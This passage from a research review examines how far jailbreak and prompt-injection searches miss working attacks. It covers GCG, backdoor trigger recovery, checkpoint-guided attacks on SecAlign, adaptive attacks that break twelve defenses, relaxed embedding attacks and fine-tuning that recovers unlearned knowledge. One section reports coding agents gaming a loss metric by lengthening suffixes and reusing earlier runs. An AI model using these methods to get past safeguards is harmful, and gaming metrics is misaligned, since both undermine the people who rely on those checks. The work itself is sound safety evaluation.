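| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

On model 1, the best of 12 submissions achieved only about two thirds of the planted trigger's effect. The best submissions on the other four models did much better, but a single team would usually have done worse than the best of 12. Over all five models, the median submission achieved about half of the planted triggers' total effect.

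The top two teams also had help that would not be available in a search for natural jailbreaks. All five models came from the same base model, and training on a trigger had shifted the embeddings of its tokens. These teams could compare the models and narrow the vocabulary to the tokens whose embeddings had shifted most. The third-placed team, which combined a genetic algorithm with GCG, achieved 65% of the planted effect.

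A model's worst-case behavior can be worse than what its planted trigger produces, although Rando and colleagues call these triggers a "strong upperbound" on undesired behavior. On model 4, two submissions produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, though the report's text mentions only one.

More recent methods can recover some planted triggers exactly. *GPT, But Backwards* reports that SODA recovered six triggers from a model built for the 2023 competition, but SODA used the model's output scores in response to each trigger, which the competitors did not have. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods, CSO and ML, on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both always recovered a one-token trigger. On a two-token trigger, CSO's recovery score was between 70% and 95%, depending on the model, while ML never recovered it. On a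 three-token trigger, CSO's average score was 88% and ML's was 36%. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several older methods, which sometimes found a one-token trigger but did far worse on a three-token one. We would expect this if the main difficulty is finding tokens that work only in combination.

### Following a model through its training

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, measured the search gap without planting anything. They attacked models fine-tuned with SecAlign, a defense against prompt injection. During fine-tuning, a developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Early checkpoints are easy to attack, and neighboring checkpoints are very similar.

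Yang and colleagues first ran GCG on the undefended model until it found a suffix that worked. They then started the attack on the next checkpoint from this suffix, and a few more steps were often enough to make it work again. They repeated this until they reached the finished model. For SecAlign, they used about 100 checkpoints per model, chosen where training was changing the model most. GCG ran for up to 1,000 steps at each checkpoint but moved on early if the loss had not improved for 250 steps.

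They compared this method with ordinary GCG on 50 tasks per model. Ordinary GCG attacked only the finished model, first with the standard 500 steps and then with as many steps as the checkpoint method had used on that task:

| Model with SecAlign | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal step limit | Checkpoint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

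These percentages give a minimum miss rate for GCG. On Llama, the checkpoint method found working suffixes for 44 of the 50 tasks, while GCG with the same step limit succeeded on 6. GCG therefore missed at least 38 of the 44 tasks with a known solution, or 86%. By the same calculation, it missed at least 77% on Mistral and 62% on Qwen.

The comparison at equal step limits is slightly unfair to ordinary GCG, because it also had to stop when its loss stalled. It may have left many steps unused, and restarts might have helped. But even Pandya and colleagues' attention-based loss succeeded on only a fifth of similar tasks on Llama with 20 free tokens. Although the tasks and set-ups differ, their search probably also missed many existing suffixes.

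The checkpoint method also helped BEAST, an attack that uses no gradients. BEAST succeeded on none of 20 tasks when it attacked the finished Llama model directly, but on 80% when it went through the checkpoints. Both attacks seem to have failed mainly because they began from a poor starting point, and reaching a better one took many small steps. The GCG version succeeded on 20% of tasks with 5 checkpoints, 45% with 12, and 100% with 64.

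Yang and colleagues used SecAlign's training checkpoints to find the suffix, but it works on the finished model without them and belongs to the same set of 20-token suffixes that ordinary GCG was searching. It therefore counts toward the model's worst-case behavior, regardless of how it was found. Because real attackers rarely have access to training checkpoints, the comparison with ordinary GCG would be unfair as a measure of how likely an outsider is to break SecAlign.

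An outsider may not need the real checkpoints. Yang and colleagues created 51 artificial ones by averaging the weights of the undefended and finished Llama models in different proportions, and attacks using these succeeded on 90% of 20 tasks. They also used the real checkpoints to find a single suffix that worked across many tasks. The search never used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defense, but the suffix still succeeded on it 64% of the time. Suffixes from ordinary GCG never worked on that model.

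### Harmful requests and larger models

Most of these tests require a search to produce one particular harmless text. A harmful request has many acceptable answers and often many working prompts, so a search should find *some* jailbreak more easily than these miss rates suggest. Even so, Liao and Sun found working suffixes for at least 55 harmful requests on which GCG had generated none. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found jailbreaks by first weakening a model's safety training, which is similar to starting from an early checkpoint. Searches therefore miss working prompts for harmful requests too, but how often is much less certain. These experiments also mostly measure whether a search found any working prompt, and the prompt it finds may be far less harmful than the worst one.

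It is also unclear whether larger models widen the gap. Tan and colleagues attributed GCG's lower success on larger models to a harder search. But in Skapars and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL was easier to invert than a Qwen model a third of its size, and CSO recovered triggers about as well from the 12-billion-parameter model as from much smaller ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that searches on larger models will still produce the target texts but recover even fewer of the planted triggers, and leaves testing this to future work.

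None of the models in these experiments is close to the size of a current frontier model, and a miss rate for GCG on an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for a different search on a much larger one. The developer of a frontier model could measure its own search by planting triggers in a copy of the model. This test might overstate how well the search works, because planted triggers can leave traces, such as the shifted embeddings in Rando and colleagues' competition, that natural weaknesses would not. Checkpoint-guided search avoids this problem because it looks for natural weaknesses in the finished model. Developers can already save the necessary checkpoints during safety training, and Yang and colleagues estimate that the search costs about as much as a standard evaluation.

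## How much did success rates rise under stronger search?

Stronger attacks have often raised the measured success rate on a model by 50 percentage points or more. Many of the largest increases came after initial tests that used almost no search. In two experiments that changed only the optimizer, the rates rose by 18 and 32 points.

If two tests use the same prompt set, requests and judge, and both measure accurately, the first test fell short of the worst-case success rate by at least the amount the rate rose in the second. But researchers often change several things between tests, and the rise then combines different parts of the shortfall.

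Earlier research on image classifiers found that some defenses seemed robust only because they hid the useful gradients that gradient-based attacks rely on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways this happens: a defense can include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness that makes the gradient noisy, or run a network so many times in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a way around each and reports breaking seven of the nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reported breaking 13 recent defenses, although their developers had tried to design attacks specifically against them and no single strategy would have broken all 13.

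### A different prompt or a better start

The developers of HarmBench trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, and GCG then succeeded on only 6% of their harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached 100% against R2D2 on a different set of 50 requests, without using gradients.

Their attack was PRS, which combines a hand-written prompt with random search. Boreiko and colleagues later tested it against their own filter. PRS adds a 25-token suffix to the prompt. Each step changes a few neighboring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes a chosen first word of the answer more likely. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times.

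On R2D2, the wording of the prompt mattered much more than the search. The usual prompt succeeded 8% of the time on its own and 12% with random search. Another prompt, which included an example for the model to imitate, succeeded 90% of the time before any search, and random search raised that to 100%. R2D2 had learned to refuse a request followed by an odd suffix, and the second prompt had a different structure. GCG's low rate on this model therefore seems to come largely from a restriction gap.

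The 6% and 100% success rates are not directly comparable because HarmBench used its own requests and judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score. The rise from 12% to 90% avoids this problem because both figures come from the same requests and judge.

Search mattered more on Llama 2 7B. The usual prompt never worked on its own, but adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. GCG had reached 54% on this model in an earlier study, so random search did about as well without gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues then started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which raised the rate to 100% with the same prompt set, surrogate loss, requests and judge. The first search had therefore missed a working suffix for about half of the requests, much as ordinary GCG missed suffixes that checkpoint-guided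 search found.

Repeated attempts can also raise success rates. PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases the request, succeeded 46% of the time on Llama 2 7B with one attempt per request and 92% of the time with ten.

The results show why one fixed attack is a poor test, although these models are now old. The prompt that worked well on R2D2 was less effective on Llama 2, and starting the search with a suffix from an easier request barely helped on R2D2.

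### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a protective instruction that an optimizer tuned against known attacks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model through training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that screen text for attacks.

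The last two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats a failure as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, MELON flags the data as containing an instruction.

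Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a text, saw the target's response and a score, and revised the text over five rounds. Training then made the model more likely to write texts that scored well.
- The search attack kept a pool of earlier attempts, asked a language model to improve some of them, and used another model to score the results. It could try up to 800 texts per case.
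- The human attack was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They chose whichever attacks they expected to work best against each defense. For most of the prompt-injection defenses, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools for tasks such as sending email and planning travel. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack text with the search attack on two models:

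| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
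| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Someone who tried only the standard text would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defense. When the search succeeded, it typically needed only about 58 attempts against GPT-5 Mini without a defense and about 13 against Gemini.

The search had many chances to succeed, while the standard text was a single attack, so these rates don't show how reliably each text works. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't exploited a flaw in the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing much about the defense.

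The other defenses did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and circuit breakers. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do a different task from the one the user had requested, and the model did that task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defense.

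Knowing how a defense works also helps an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. The informed attacker wrote instructions that took effect only when the model was handling the user's real request.

Nasr and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient search, only against RPO, so their results are too limited to rank gradient search properly among the four attacks. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. GCG also couldn't be run on Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, because their weights are not public.

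Humans did best overall. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69% and so missed a working attack in nine. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done much better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

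### Changing only the optimizer

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better optimizer could achieve without a longer suffix or more computation. Panfilov and colleagues gave AI coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, a library of more than 30 published attacks. An agent wrote a new optimizer, ran it, checked the loss and tried again. Two series of experiments produced 124 and 189 versions. Panfilov and colleagues measured computation in arithmetic operations, so an optimizer that used more operations per step could take fewer steps.

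One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies text as harmful or safe. An attack succeeded if it made the model approve a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The best existing method succeeded 48% of the time, and the best agent-designed method succeeded 80% of the time. Each success is a misclassification by a safety filter, so these rates do not measure how harmful another model's answers would be.

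The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B. As in the earlier SecAlign tests, the attacker had 20 free tokens to make the model print a harmless word. The best existing method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded on 82% of 50 tasks, while the best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50. The agents had developed these methods on other models, so the improvement did not depend on studying Meta-SecAlign. However, the searches could return token sequences that no text produces, so an attacker who can send only text might not be able to reproduce all 50 successes.

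### Random targets with a known solution

The agents were working on a simpler problem when they developed the methods that broke Meta-SecAlign. They were searching for a prompt that makes a model output a random sequence of tokens. This task doesn't require judging whether an output is harmful, so the loss directly measures how well the search did.

Codex, running GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. Because the prompt was longer than the target, the search could start from a prompt that already contained it. On new targets for Qwen2.5-7B, this led to an average loss of 0.04 per token, or a probability of about 96% for a typical target token. Panfilov and colleagues left the shortcut out of their main comparison because they wanted better optimizers rather than better starting points. But every other method could have found the same prompts, so the result shows how much those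 methods missed.

Ordinary GCG ended with a loss of 7.62, or a probability of about 0.05% per token. After tuning, the best existing method reached 2.24, or about 11%. One of Claude's best methods reached 0.27, or about 76%, so even the tuned existing method had missed better prompts, although its search gap was far smaller than GCG's.

The shortcut helped little with a more realistic goal. On Meta-SecAlign, the version that used it did worse than the best existing method.

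Claude's optimizer was not the best on every model either. The table gives the average loss per token on random targets, with lower values meaning a better search. The middle column uses whichever existing method did best on that model, including tuned versions:

| Model | Ordinary GCG | Best existing method | Claude's optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
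| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The new optimizer did slightly worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2 7B and clearly worse than ADC, a method from 2024, on Gemma 2 2B. The comparison somewhat favors the existing methods, because the middle column shows the best of dozens of results for each model. Still, a tester who replaced every older optimizer with the new one would get worse results on some models.

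### Where the improvements came from

Most of the improvements came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. Claude's optimizer in the table combines ADC with a technique that rescales gradients as they pass back through the model. Like SODA, ADC works with a mixture of tokens at each position, which it gradually narrows to a single token. Another agent, running Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination.

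Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss over the five models from 4.43 to 3.26. The agents' more original ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as replacing some tokens at random when a search stops improving. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm and regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. The ideas needed to close much of the earlier search gap were therefore already public.

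The agents also lowered the loss without improving the optimizer. In one series of experiments, Claude ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix, selecting random starts that happened to work well, and reusing the best suffix from earlier runs. The loss on the training problems fell to 0.028, but these versions did not work well on new problems. Panfilov and colleagues excluded them. Otherwise, the effect of a larger prompt set or extra computation could have been mistaken for a better optimizer.

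### Comparing the rises

The next table lists what changed between the first attack and the later one. Only some of the rises isolate the effect of better search:

| Model or defense | First attack | Later attack | First rate | Later rate | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG | New prompt and random search | 6% | 100% | Prompt set, optimizer, loss, requests and judge | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
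| Llama 2 7B | PAP, one attempt | PAP, ten attempts | 46% | 92% | Number of attempts | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Random search | Random search from an easier request's suffix | 50% | 100% | Starting point | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | Standard text | Search attack | 30% | 100% | Prompts tried and number of attempts | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, AgentDojo | Standard text | Search attack | 5% | 96% | Prompts tried and number of attempts | Nasr and colleagues |
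| MELON on Llama 3.3 70B | Search attack | Search attack that knows the defense | 76% | 95% | Attacker's knowledge | Nasr and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Best existing method | Agent-designed method | 48% | 80% | Optimizer | Panfilov and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, printing a word | Best existing method, tuned | Agent-designed method | 82% | 100% | Optimizer | Panfilov and colleagues |

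Meta-SecAlign-70B appears twice, with a rise of 91 points in one row and 18 in the other. The two tests used different tasks, and their first attacks also differed in strength. The 91-point rise started from a standard text. The other started from a tuned optimizer that already succeeded on most tasks, so the success rate could rise by only 18 points. The size of a rise therefore depends heavily on how weak the first attack was.

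### Did researchers pick defenses that were easy to break?

These cases could exaggerate the usual rise, because researchers tend to attack defenses they expect to break, and successful attacks make more interesting papers. Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses, such as CaMeL, that plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted data. Attacks were certain to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, so including them would have lowered the average success rate. But these defenses suit only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read data before deciding what to do.

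The choice of weak defenses can't explain all of the evidence. The 2018 study of image classifiers covered nine defenses from one conference, not just a few that looked weak, and broke seven. Nasr and colleagues also tested models with no added defense as a baseline. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, moving from the standard text to search raised the success rate by 65 to 75 percentage points. Across all 32 combinations of model and defense in their AgentDojo results, including those without a defense, the median rise was 71 points and the smallest was 47. Large rises thus seem common when a test moves from a standard text to an adaptive search.

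The gain is harder to predict when the first search is already strong. In the random-target tests, Claude's optimizer beat the best existing method on three of the five models, though by a very small margin on one, and lost on the other two. A team that already tunes and compares many optimizers might gain a lot from another one or nothing at all, and there are too few controlled comparisons to estimate the typical gain.

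## Can a relaxed problem give an upper bound?

A relaxed problem can in principle give an upper bound on the worst case if someone finds its true maximum or proves an upper limit on it. Attacks on relaxed prompts do neither, because they rely on gradient search, which can miss the relaxed maximum just as GCG can miss the best text prompt. Even when these attacks get close to the maximum, it is often too high to be a useful bound for text prompts.

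### Relaxation and the integrality gap

A relaxation is an easier problem that allows every solution to the original problem, plus others. Its maximum is at least as high as the original maximum, because the best original solution is still allowed.

Suppose we want to choose as many corners of a triangle as possible, but no two chosen corners may share an edge. Every pair of corners shares an edge, so we can choose only one. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for a chosen corner and 0 for any other. The rule is then

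x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1.

To relax the problem, we allow fractions between 0 and 1. Taking half of each corner satisfies all three constraints and gives a total of 1.5. No larger total is possible, because adding the constraints yields 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3.

The difference between 1.5 and 1 is the integrality gap, which some authors define as a ratio instead. The upper bound of 1.5 is still useful here because a real choice has a whole-number total, so nobody can choose two corners. But with 100 points, each joined to all the others, taking half of each point gives a total of 50, while a real choice can still contain only one point, so the upper bound is correct but almost useless.

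A relaxed solution also may not convert into a real one. Rounding the three halves up selects every corner, which breaks the rule, and rounding them down selects none. A relaxed solution that isn't optimal may not give an upper bound either. For example, selecting 0.3 of each corner gives a total of 0.9, which is less than the true answer of 1.

### Relaxed prompts

A language model converts each token into an embedding before doing anything else, so anyone with the weights can skip the tokens and supply vectors directly. One relaxation allows a mixture of tokens at each position. If the vocabulary's embeddings are e₁ to e_V, the model receives

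w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_V e_V,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Ordinary text puts all the weight on one token. A looser relaxation allows any vector at all. With the same fixed request and the same number of free positions,

text worst case ≤ mixture worst case ≤ free-vector worst case.

These inequalities hold only if the relaxed set contains every permitted text prompt. Some defenses train a model to resist small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request. The small region around a request does not contain its rewordings or most prompts that add a suffix to it, so resistance within that region does not bound the worst case over text prompts. *MixAT* (2025) tested models trained with one such defense, CAT, against several text attacks. For 67.5% to 82.5% of requests, depending on the model, at least one attack succeeded.

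### What gradient search finds

Gradient search works well on relaxed prompts because it can take small steps, over which the slope of the loss reliably predicts how the loss will change. But the search can still stop at a local optimum. Suppose the text worst case is 0.60 and the relaxed maximum is 0.95. A search might stop at 0.80, which is above the text worst case, or at 0.40, which is below it. The tester sees only the value where the search stopped and can't tell whether it is above or below the text worst case.

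Both outcomes seem to occur in practice. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced the circuit-breaker defense and tested it with an attack on free embeddings, which they treated as a stand-in for a worst-case attacker. These are its success rates on HarmBench requests, next to those of the most successful text attack on each model:

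| Model | Best text attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| R2D2, trained to resist GCG | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Cygnet, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and other controls | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The embedding attack did worse than text attacks on the first three models and better on the other three. The comparison is inexact because some text attacks reword the whole request and may produce prompts outside the set that the embedding attack relaxes. Still, a text attack in the same table reached 23.3% on Mistral with circuit breakers, so the embedding attack's 15.7% was not an upper bound.

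The embedding attack had also fallen short of the relaxed maximum, by more than 40 percentage points on both Mistral and Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) switched to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component, and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. Without any tuning, these two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. They then generated 20 answers per request over the course of the search and counted a success if any of them was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%. Twenty chances make success easier, so the 100% does not mean that a single relaxed prompt produced harm every time.

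*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compares relaxed and text searches on a harmless task, making a model answer English questions in German. Both searches looked for a 20-position suffix that would reproduce the internal activations of a model being pushed toward German. The relaxed search built the suffix from free vectors instead of text. On Gemma 2 2B, free vectors succeeded on 93.3% of 30 questions and text on 86.7%. On Qwen3 1.7B, free vectors succeeded on 70.0% and text on 96.7%. Akar describes the free-vector search as an upper bound on how well a suffix can match the activations, but a gradient search can miss the best match, so the bound isn't guaranteed. Matching activations is also only a surrogate for answering in German, so the free vectors on Qwen may have matched them better and still produced less German.

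### Rounding back to text

Relaxation is more useful as a way of searching for text prompts. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, introduced the PGD attack that they later combined with judged harm. It starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and repeats four operations:

1. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the surrogate loss.
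2. It adjusts them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1 again. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, because the method subtracts 0.2 from each and replaces negative results with zero.
3. It concentrates the weight on fewer tokens by limiting 1 − (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_V²). This quantity is 0.5 for an equal mixture of two tokens, 0.18 for a mixture of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for a single token.
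4. It rounds the mixture by taking the heaviest token at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting prompt, and remembers the best such prompt so far.

The attack returns the best rounded prompt and discards the relaxed one. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case over text prompts, provided the tokens correspond to text someone could type.

In one example, the second and third operations narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 7B, PGD had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83%, and GBDA, an earlier continuous method, on 40%. An answer counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so its time per request is the total running time divided by 25. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD sometimes took many steps to find a better text prompt,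 and that effective text prompts seem much harder to find than effective relaxed ones.

Rounding an optimized embedding to real tokens only at the end can destroy the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an embedding that still worked after small changes. Replacing it with the nearest vocabulary tokens was a much larger change, and the loss typically returned to its pre-optimization level.

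Later methods try to keep the relaxed prompt close to text or reduce the damage from rounding. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds a penalty that makes the optimized embeddings easier to convert into tokens. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) multiply the weights by positive factors, so no weight can become negative, and then rescale them to add up to 1. They prove that their method converges, but a search can converge to a local optimum. In the judged-harm version of PGD, Geisler and colleagues sample the model's answers to the rounded prompt, so the search uses the model's responses to actual text.

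Embedding search is still in use. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 46 models by optimizing embeddings, converting them to text, and judging only the answers to that text. As with PGD, the success rates come from actual prompts, so they give only lower bounds.

### A relaxation with no gap

One relaxation has the same maximum as the original problem. The attacker chooses a separate probability distribution over tokens for each position, instead of mixing embeddings, and tries to maximize E[p(x)], the expected harm probability of a prompt x drawn from these distributions.

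This expected value is an average of the harm probabilities of real prompts, so it can't exceed the text worst case. It equals the worst case if the distributions put all their weight on the most harmful prompt, so the integrality gap is zero. A mixture of embeddings can have a nonzero gap because the model processes the average of several embeddings, and its answer to that average can be more harmful than its answer to any of the tokens.

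Rounding need not lower the harm probability either. Suppose the expected harm probability is 0.30. This is an average over the tokens that could fill the first position, so at least one of those tokens keeps the expected value at 0.30 or more when fixed there. Repeating this for each remaining position produces a text prompt with a harm probability of at least 0.30.

But finding the maximum remains as hard as before. In the earlier two-token example, the harm probabilities were 0.10 for AA, 0.05 for AB and BA, and 0.90 for BB. If a and b are the chances of drawing B in the first and second positions, then

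E[p(x)] = 0.10 − 0.05a − 0.05b + 0.90ab.

The slope with respect to a is −0.05 + 0.90b, which is positive only if b is greater than about 0.056. The same condition applies with a and b swapped. If both chances start at 0.5, gradient ascent leads to BB and finds the true worst case. If both start at 0.05, it leads to AA and gives 0.10.

An even start works well with only two tokens. Now suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all of them except B behave like A. An even start gives B a probability of 0.00001, far below 0.056, so the search moves away from the worst prompt. The one-token search got stuck in the same way. A method that always avoided this would also solve the original problem, because any distribution that achieves the maximum can produce only worst-case prompts, and a single draw from it would give us one.

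GBDA approximates this approach by learning a distribution for each position and giving the model samples that are close to single tokens. GBDA still did far worse than PGD on Vicuna, even though PGD's mixtures can have a gap. A small gap makes the relaxed maximum more informative but does not make it easier to find.

### When the relaxed maximum is too high

Finding the relaxed maximum does not help if it is near 1 for every model, because the worst case over text is a probability and so cannot exceed 1 anyway.

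Image attacks were early evidence that this might happen. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors and processes them alongside the embeddings of the text. Pixels can change in very small steps, so gradient search works well on them. Carlini and colleagues started from random images and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, and it needed only small changes to the images. In the same paper, the best text attack on Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, succeeded only 8% of the time.

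These results showed that some vectors lead to toxic output, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues expected better text attacks to succeed. But the results could not establish that harmful text prompts exist, because text may not come close to the vectors that an image produces. For a model that accepts images, an image attack needs no relaxation because the image is already part of the prompt set. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound for that system. The same is true of free vectors when attackers can run the model on their own computers.

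Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They study a common design in which each layer first normalizes its input, then processes it, and finally adds the result to the original input:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here LN is the normalization and f is the rest of the layer. To produce a chosen output y, we need an input x that satisfies

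x = y − f(LN(x)).

Normalization limits the size of the vector that f receives. If f is continuous, its output therefore has some maximum length M, and the right-hand side lies within M of y. The right-hand side then maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the input we need. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to whole transformers with this design. Safety training changes f but leaves it continuous, so it cannot remove this property.

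To demonstrate the result, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's final layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. GPT-2 was trained years earlier, so it could not have learned the sentence.

The attacker in the theorem has much more freedom than one writing a jailbreak. The attacker sets the vectors at every position, including any that would normally hold a fixed request or the chat template, and each vector can be as large as necessary. The output is the final vectors at all positions after a single pass, whereas a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to text prompts. Their proof shows that a suitable input exists but gives no efficient way to find it.

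Under these assumptions, we can learn almost nothing about safety from the relaxed maximum. Jiang and Haghtalab show that if a token's embedding is sufficiently distinct from the others, some input vectors make that token almost certain to come next. This would hold even for a model that never produces the token in response to any text.

For this reason, Schwinn and Geisler recommend caution when a model appears to resist unrestricted embedding attacks. The same attack reached a 100% success rate on three other models, including Llama 2 7B, so a low rate more likely reflects a weak search than a safe model. A useful upper bound would need a tighter relaxation and a method that provably accounts for every point in it, as formal verification tries to do.

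### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Che and colleagues gave the tester extra freedom in a different way, by altering the model itself. If a small change to the weights brings back a dangerous ability, the model probably still had that ability, and some prompt might bring it back too.

They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Eight unlearning methods supplied eight checkpoints each, and the remaining model was a public release. Che and colleagues measured how accurately each model answered multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge. They then applied five text attacks, including GCG, and six attacks that tampered with the model. Two of these changed its embeddings or internal activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it for a small number of steps. The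 table shows some of the results, on a scale where guessing would score about 0.25:

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning with circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Unlearning with ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Unlearning with TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

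A tester who used only text attacks would have concluded that circuit breakers had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning recovered most of it. It seems unlikely that fine-tuning taught the models this knowledge anew rather than recovering it, because for six of the eight methods, a single update using 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted better, but left the model barely able to write fluently.

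The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then compared it with a private attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which only the authors affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also helped to predict how well the strongest text attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering attacks were among the four.

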